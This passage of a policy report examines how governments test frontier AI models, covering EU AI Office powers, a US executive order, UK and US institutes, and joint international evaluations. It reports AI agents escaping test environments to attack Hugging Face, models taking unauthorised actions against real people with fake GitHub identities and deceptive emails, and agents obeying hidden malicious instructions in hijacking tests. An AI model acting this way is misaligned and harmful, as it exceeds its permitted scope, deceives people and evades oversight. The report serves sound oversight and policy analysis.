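| Power to delay or stop a release | Keep the model off the market until the authority is satisfied | The release is illegal, and selling the model brings further penalties |

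An authority without a right of access depends mainly on the company's own account of its model. Officials who have never examined the model may struggle to tell an incomplete report from a complete one. Access also makes it safer for officials to use a power to stop releases, since they can base a ban on their own tests.

California and New York require AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither state has given its officials a right to test models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).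 A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the threshold. Illinois will require independent audits.

### A worked example

A penalty can change a developer's decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company is ready to release a model and a government institute offers to test it first.

- Free expert testing is worth £4 million to the company, because the testers may find faults that would cost more to repair later.
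- Testing takes two weeks, and each week of delay costs £2 million in lost sales, or £4 million in total.
- There is a one-in-five chance of a damaging finding that would cost £15 million in repairs and bad publicity. That exposure costs £3 million on average.

The company expects to lose £3 million if it accepts (4 − 4 − 3 = −3) and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses.

Now suppose the law sets a £20 million fine for refusing, and the company sees a 50% chance of having to pay it. Refusing then costs £10 million on average, and accepting still costs £3 million, so the company lets the testers in. In general, it accepts when

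**chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of delay + cost of exposure − value of the testing.**

With these figures, the £20 million fine works as long as the company thinks the chance of paying it is above 15%.

The result changes if a rival is about to launch and each week of delay costs £20 million. Accepting would then cost £39 million, so the company would rather refuse, even if it were sure to be fined £20 million. A fixed fine can therefore fail in a commercial race, when developers have the strongest reason to cut testing short. Legislators could tie the fine to the company's size. For a company with £10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be £300 million, and a 13% chance of paying it would be enough to offset the £39 million cost of accepting. Legislators could also let the authority block the release until testing is complete. Refusing would then save no time, and the company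 would lose another £20 million for each week it refused.

A company's decision also depends on what it expects testing to find. At the original £2 million a week, suppose the company already suspects a serious fault and puts the chance of a damaging finding at four in five. Accepting testing then costs £12 million, more than the expected fine of £10 million. Voluntary testing, or mandatory testing backed by a weak penalty, is therefore likely to miss some of the models that most need it.

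The example leaves out the goodwill a company earns by cooperating and its fear of stricter laws later. Both help explain why real developers often accept testing even when there is no penalty for refusing.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers every rung of the ladder, and the AI Office enforces it for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to notify the European Commission when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing is optional, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

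For the first year the Office could only talk to companies. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses formal powers where those are not enough. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

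If talking fails, the Commission can demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 92* then allows it to test the model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Before testing, the Office must consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to provide access as a separate offence.

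In July 2026, the European Commission specified that this access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and any access the company's own employees have. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the tests. The UK institute has to negotiate for the same protection.

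Companies have protections in return. Before a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The reply period alone is longer than the UK institute's standard round of testing, so the ordinary procedure is too slow to settle a dispute over an imminent release. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a company has broken the Act.

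The Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. One set of requests asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This second set fits the pyramid, since the Office moved up a step for companies that had ignored the gentler approach.

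The summer's security incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, were a harder case. In one, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

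According to Virkkunen, the duty to notify produced reports, but they were incomplete, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Britain cannot require such reports at all. A larger fine might push the companies to monitor their agents better, but they still could not report incidents they had not noticed.

The Office's stronger powers had still not been publicly tested in early November. Nobody has yet seen how the Commission would respond if a major developer refused to hand over a model. Officials were analysing the answers to the first requests, and Virkkunen mentioned investigations only as a possibility. The Commission was also building secure environments where it could test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

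When the Act starts to apply is also disputed. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That could be a serious gap for pre-deployment testing, since on this reading the UK institute may see a model by invitation before the AI Office can demand access.

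### Bills in Britain and the United States

A law can establish an institute without giving it any power over developers. In January 2025 the British government promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Such a law would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would not have given testers access to Mythos 5.1.

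Ministers treat binding rules as a fallback. Narayan said in August 2026 that they would consider such rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The Commons committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and insists that ministers should not let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home. Prime Minister Burnham hopes to conclude such an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

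In spring 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed the most drastic option, emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Operators would be able to challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government has since rejected it.

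In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines by its ability to neutralise or get round the authorities in ways that could seriously damage national security. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It has no government backing and is unlikely to become law. Both proposals deal with extreme danger, and the government has still not introduced a bill to create the more ordinary power to examine a new model before its release.

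Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a much more drastic bill than the drafts that would establish the US centre in law. Their Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would outlaw superintelligence and halt AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations.

### Objections and replies

Researchers writing for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, warned against inflexible regulation that did "too much, too soon", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. They preferred to strengthen existing regulators, and wanted the UK's AI safety institute to be an independent scientific body without regulatory duties.

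The warning is a stronger argument against letting officials stop a release than against letting them look at a model. Legislators don't need to know which safeguards work before they grant access, and officials can use better tests under the same law as they become available. To stop a release, someone has to decide how much danger is too much, and the Commons committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds among the ten gaps in British safeguards. Given the Ada Lovelace Institute's doubts about what evaluations can establish, an authority that banned models based on today's evaluations would make some serious mistakes. This is a reason to legislate for access first and to reserve bans for emergencies until the tests are better.

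Compelled access could also deprive testers of the candour that supporters of voluntary partnership value. In the EU, the office that holds friendly dialogues also gathers evidence for fines, and the European Commission's *Article 91* allows lawyers to answer its requests on a company's behalf. A nervous company may well leave the answers to its lawyers. The Commons committee would address this by dividing the work. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the UK institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

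This division will keep engineers candid only if the law also limits what the institute must pass on to the regulator. If the regulator can demand every note the testers make, engineers will treat the two bodies as one. But the regulator needs some access, or it may not know enough to act. Parliament could copy the reporting scheme used by American airlines, with lenient treatment for faults a company reports promptly and heavy penalties for those it conceals.

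Legal powers are also of little use to officials who don't understand the models. In 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 are equal to about a fifth of the UK institute's workforce. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and it has a scientific panel whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But when it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with a developer in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best. Britain has less of a problem because a new regulator could draw on the institute's staff from its first day.

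Geography is harder for Britain to overcome. The Commission can ultimately threaten to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. Britain's market is much smaller, so a developer that disliked a British demand could more easily release its model late in Britain or not at all. A British law also could not make an American company defy its own government, which, as the September dispute suggested, may have its own reasons to keep a new model in the United States.

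## National security testing: the case for an institute close to the executive

The US government has mostly wanted to examine new models to find out whether they could help someone attack the country, a narrower purpose than that of the Commons committee or the EU AI Office. People who favour this approach think an institute should measure a short list of threats, chiefly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and dangers hidden in foreign models, and report the results to officials who can act on them. Another body would handle questions such as whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly.

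### Reasons for working close to the executive

Testers need to know the right answer to judge a model's answer, and governments keep this knowledge secret for some weapons. A private tester who asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon may be unable to tell a working method from plausible nonsense. Government experts can tell the difference, and they can sometimes share what they know in a safer form. For example, in 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

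Secure buildings also matter because a frontier model without its safeguards would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Defence and intelligence agencies already have the guarded networks and vetted staff to protect one.

Supporters also expect faster action. If testers find that a new model can break into software that hospitals use, someone has to warn the hospitals, get the software repaired and perhaps ask the developer to wait. A research institute can only write to the people responsible, but officials who work for the president or prime minister can start on all three tasks the same day. They can also get a busy leader to read the result.

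### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the US had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Kyle gave the institute a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how AI could help people commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also promised that the institute would work more closely with the government's defence laboratory and the rest of the national security community.

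The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. This was largely true of its testing, since its staff had studied cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons from the start. But the founding document had also listed harm to society among the first subjects for evaluation, and the new name made it harder to argue that discrimination belonged among them.

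### The American mandate

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under President Biden. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Within four months, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, looking mainly at biology, hacking and software development.

In November 2024 it also set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which brought in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, including ten national laboratories. The taskforce gave it access to weapons designers, whom a measurement agency does not have on its own staff.

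Testing of unreleased models was therefore largely about national security before Donald Trump returned to office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also traces the centre's current tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks to the Biden years. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the renamed centre its other duties, which concern American industry and foreign models. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He was partly responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose assistant had alarmed Washington that January.

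In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

In May 2026 NIST presented the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as part of this programme. The centre had revised its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, and NIST expected the testing to help the government clearly understand both each model and international competition. To address the problem of secrecy between testers and companies, the centre had also joined the non-profit OpenMined in March to develop evaluation methods that keep data confidential, according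 to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

### Testing DeepSeek

The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek under its new mandate on 30 September 2025. Staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

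One set of tests concerned hijacking. Testers gave an AI agent an ordinary job and hid a malicious instruction in the material it had to read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey the hidden instruction. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The other results also favoured the American models:

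| What the centre measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliance with plainly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94%, the American comparison models with 8% |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
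| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many |

The first row and the hijacking result would help any company deciding which model to trust with its email. The cost comparison has little to do with security, and Lutnick used the report to argue that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The centre thus measured a rival's product for a department whose job is to promote American business. The figures may still be right, and because DeepSeek had published its weights, outsiders could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. But outsiders can check only published results, and administration officials stopped publication in June 2026.

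### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine such models. President Trump rejected the draft because he feared it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies also worried a long review could stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

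In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's tests don't measure help with biological or chemical weapons, so that work remains with the US centre under its own agreements. The order does not name the centre, although the centre's parent agency, NIST, has a consultative role.

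The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, but has not published it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed it in Washington on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefing. The fullest account is *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

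| Question | The order's text | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Which agencies? | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA design the process; the NSA's director decides which models it covers | A mixture of administration officials reviews each model |
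| When? | For up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| How do officials protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's own staff |
| What follows from a bad result? | No stated consequence, and no authority for compulsory licensing | Unknown |

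In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe them as a period before public release.

The test's purpose partly explains the apparent oversight in the last row of the table. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is useful to the people defending the hospital if they get it before attackers do, so a high score doesn't mean the model has failed. The order therefore lets the government and the developer choose trusted partners for early access. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check newly found software flaws and distribute repairs. The best argument for putting testers near the executive is that a finding about a model can lead directly to a repaired computer system, even if the developer changes nothing.

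The reported exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem after release. American officials cannot make a Chinese company wait 30 days, and the US centre can test published weights anyway, but American companies release open weights too.

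### When the government dislikes what it finds

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government considered dangerous. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone, according to Fortune (2026).

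The department had acted on research into a jailbreak. A cybersecurity executive who saw the research told Fortune that it was not aimed at offensive use. Anthropic then added a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, but if it is accurate, the department's specialists thought well of the safeguards that had worried the department enough to ban the models.

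Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on how to release future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after the administration had approved. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI's consent meant little after what had happened to Anthropic. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with disclosure and judicial review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group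 on the political right, also concluded that the voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval in practice.

The president could not have created a licensing system openly. Just Security points out that he would have needed a new or existing law that gave him the power, and that the order invokes none. Export controls rest on separate legal authority, and the Commerce Department used them without waiting for the new testing process.

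Those controls resemble the penalty default that British ministers lack. They are crude and harm both sides, since they also cut off people who were using the models for defence. But a penalty default encourages cooperation only if companies know what cooperation requires. Anthropic had given the centre access to its models since 2024, and the government still banned two of them. Some suspected that the ban was connected to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied this. A developer in Anthropic's position might reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the White House matters as much as fixing its safeguards.

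Companies have continued to take part. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither side has to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra changed because of the review.

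### The Super Intelligence Force

In early autumn Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

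Under the Force's charter, Clayton and his colleagues are to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The Force doesn't replace the June order or run its tests. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) noted that it has no statutory authority. The Force could recommend changes to the testing framework, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would still have their duties under the order.

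The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to report, which points to February 2027, and had not reported by early December. On 3 December its members met six developers to set dates for carrying out the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The Force may not last long enough to act on its advice. Its charter allows it to be extended or its work to be transferred to another body, according to *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (TechRadar).

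### What a narrow mandate leaves out

Critics worry that a security tester will ignore discrimination, wider harm to society and the loss of human control over AI. They are right about discrimination. The British government said that its institute would not focus on bias, and the US centre's list of "demonstrable risks" does not include it.

A supporter could reply that neither body is well suited to that work. Whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends heavily on the employer's data and on how managers use the scores, and a specialist in nerve agents has no particular expertise in either. That division of labour is fair if somebody else does the testing, but British regulators have no power to do it before a release. The subject has therefore moved from a body with access to models to regulators that lack it.

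The two countries treat harm to society differently. Researchers at the UK institute helped run a study, published in *Science* in December 2025, that measured how much 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. The institute has also studied people who turn to AI for emotional support, so its remit in practice is broader than its name suggests. The US centre's published list of duties includes nothing comparable, although its search for Chinese propaganda in DeepSeek's models was in a sense a study of political influence.

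Work on loss of control has mostly continued under the security mandate, although critics think the mandate ended it. The UK institute still studies the subject, and the US centre drew on its own tests of frontier models when it helped write October's guidance on control incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance advises developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down and confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it work again.

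Hacking tests can also reveal control problems that nobody set out to measure. In July 2026 the UK institute gave two models internet access for cyber evaluations and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours but did not fully understand why the models had left the test environment for real targets. A tester who recorded only whether each hacking task succeeded would have missed the more worrying result. The American order could lead testers to make that mistake, because its classified threshold measures what a model can do, not whether it stays within its instructions.

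Secrecy may be a more serious weakness than the choice of subjects. Some of it is unavoidable, since a public list of hacking tasks would help attackers. But the administration has also withheld the framework, which the order does not require it to classify. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for the unclassified parts, including the terms for participating companies, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Allies also lack information, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

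Classified tests still need someone to check them for mistakes. The NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold and also decides which models cross it. Expertise elsewhere in the process is uneven. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury knows enough about AI to lead. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency whose work people can see and question.

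The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change that would keep the tests secret. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Security agencies would still make the final decision, but people with security clearance who had no part in writing a test could tell them when the test was wrong.

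## Shared testing: the case for a network of institutes and private auditors

Supporters of shared testing want outsiders to check every important evaluation, not only the classified ones, and they don't think a single national body should do all the testing. Some want institutes in several countries to run the same tests and compare results. Others want private auditors to do most of the testing, supervised by a public body.

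### The international network

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to build a network of institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the reasoning. Shared definitions would spare a company from proving its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, and institutes could divide up research instead of repeating it. CSIS also wanted the US to lead, because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies.

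According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Their resources were very unequal. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* puts the UK institute's initial funding at over £100 million and the US institute's at $10 million for 2024–25.

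In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name fits the members' three joint exercises, in which they mainly studied how to test models and never tried to rule on whether a particular model was safe to release.

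### Three joint exercises

| Results presented | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Two agents for fraud and data leaks; two open models for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; for hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |

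The first exercise gives the clearest evidence that institutes should compare results. All three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Each supplied eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the US, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

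The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the mistakes Singapore had counted against the model came from the test set-up. A team working alone would have had little reason to look for the faults.

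The teams' scores differed more on the reading test, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore, which supplied four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, which supplied none. The gap came from the different amounts of help the teams gave the model, not from a bug that could be fixed, so the sensible response was to report how far the score moved.

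The institutes had deliberately picked easy public benchmarks to try out the process, so nothing depended on these results. A nine-point gap would matter a great deal in a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, if a developer had promised to hold back any model that scored above a threshold and that threshold fell inside the gap.

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

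The exercise revealed more about the marking than about the models. A language model and human reviewers marked the same answers, and they disagreed on 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway, and the language model marked it as safe because of the warning. Local knowledge also helped reviewers spot a flawed prompt about copyright, which involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's work had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was harmless there and the prompt tested nothing.

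Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model earned which score. That probably made cooperation easier, but it also means a customer can't pick the safer model and neither developer has to answer for the difference.

The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one agent passed about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other about 23%, far below the pass rates for conversation. These figures overstate the danger because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or mishandling its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks.

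Having learned from the previous round, the organisers used two automatic markers instead of one and left the markers' verdicts off the sheets that human reviewers filled in. The markers still disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language.

In the hacking tests, three teams started from a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the computing budget barely helped, even for the model that kept running out. In 2026, however, the UK institute found that larger budgets did change agents' scores, so members will have to recheck settings like this with each generation of models. In the hacking tests, repeating each task mattered more than changing these settings. For roughly half of the easier set of tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed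 on others, so a single attempt at each task could have produced quite different results.

### Who can repeat a test

A network can catch mistakes this way only if several members can run the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed every member's role in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material and helped with the analysis, but there is no record that it ever ran a model. There is no record that Canada did either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

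The division of work had a drawback. In the third exercise, the automatic markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was the member best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but it had no control over the markers. There was no Indian member to notice errors in Telugu and Hindi.

Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and keep testing after the project ends. By that standard, perhaps half of the network's ten members are independent. The US did not take part in the third exercise, although the teams used its code for some of the hacking tasks. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since.

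### The first guidance

Since 2025 the members have put more of their effort into writing down what they agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that testers should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and say how uncertain the results are. The members hadn't settled how much to publish. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, with exceptions for weapons data and jailbreaks that would help an attacker.

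The first full guidance came out on 24 July 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026), 20 months after the pilot. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to score every model by the same rules, but to let prompts vary if they want to see the best a model can do. This closely fits the pilot, where testers had chosen to use different prompts but had marked differently by mistake. The guidance also advises checking a sample of automatic marks against human judgement, which both later exercises had shown to be necessary.

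The guidance is written for private and other third-party evaluators, so it could become a shared handbook for auditors. But it leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which make up most of what someone would need to judge a frontier model. The members plan to cover agents next.

### Kimi K3 and rivalry between states

Two members, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, tested an important new model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, the two bodies published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

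One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

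The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network on its own.

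The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers would have encountered. The way Moonshot hosted its model limited which tests the testers could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. The simulated network also had no defenders. The AI Security Institute planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public.

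The assessment is a weaker check of one institute by another than the 2024 pilot was, because the two bodies published a single set of scores and outsiders cannot see whether they ever disagreed. It was valuable because it was fast, telling defenders roughly what was coming four days before the planned release of the weights. It was also an exception to the American halt on publication, which had begun in June, and it concerned a Chinese rival.

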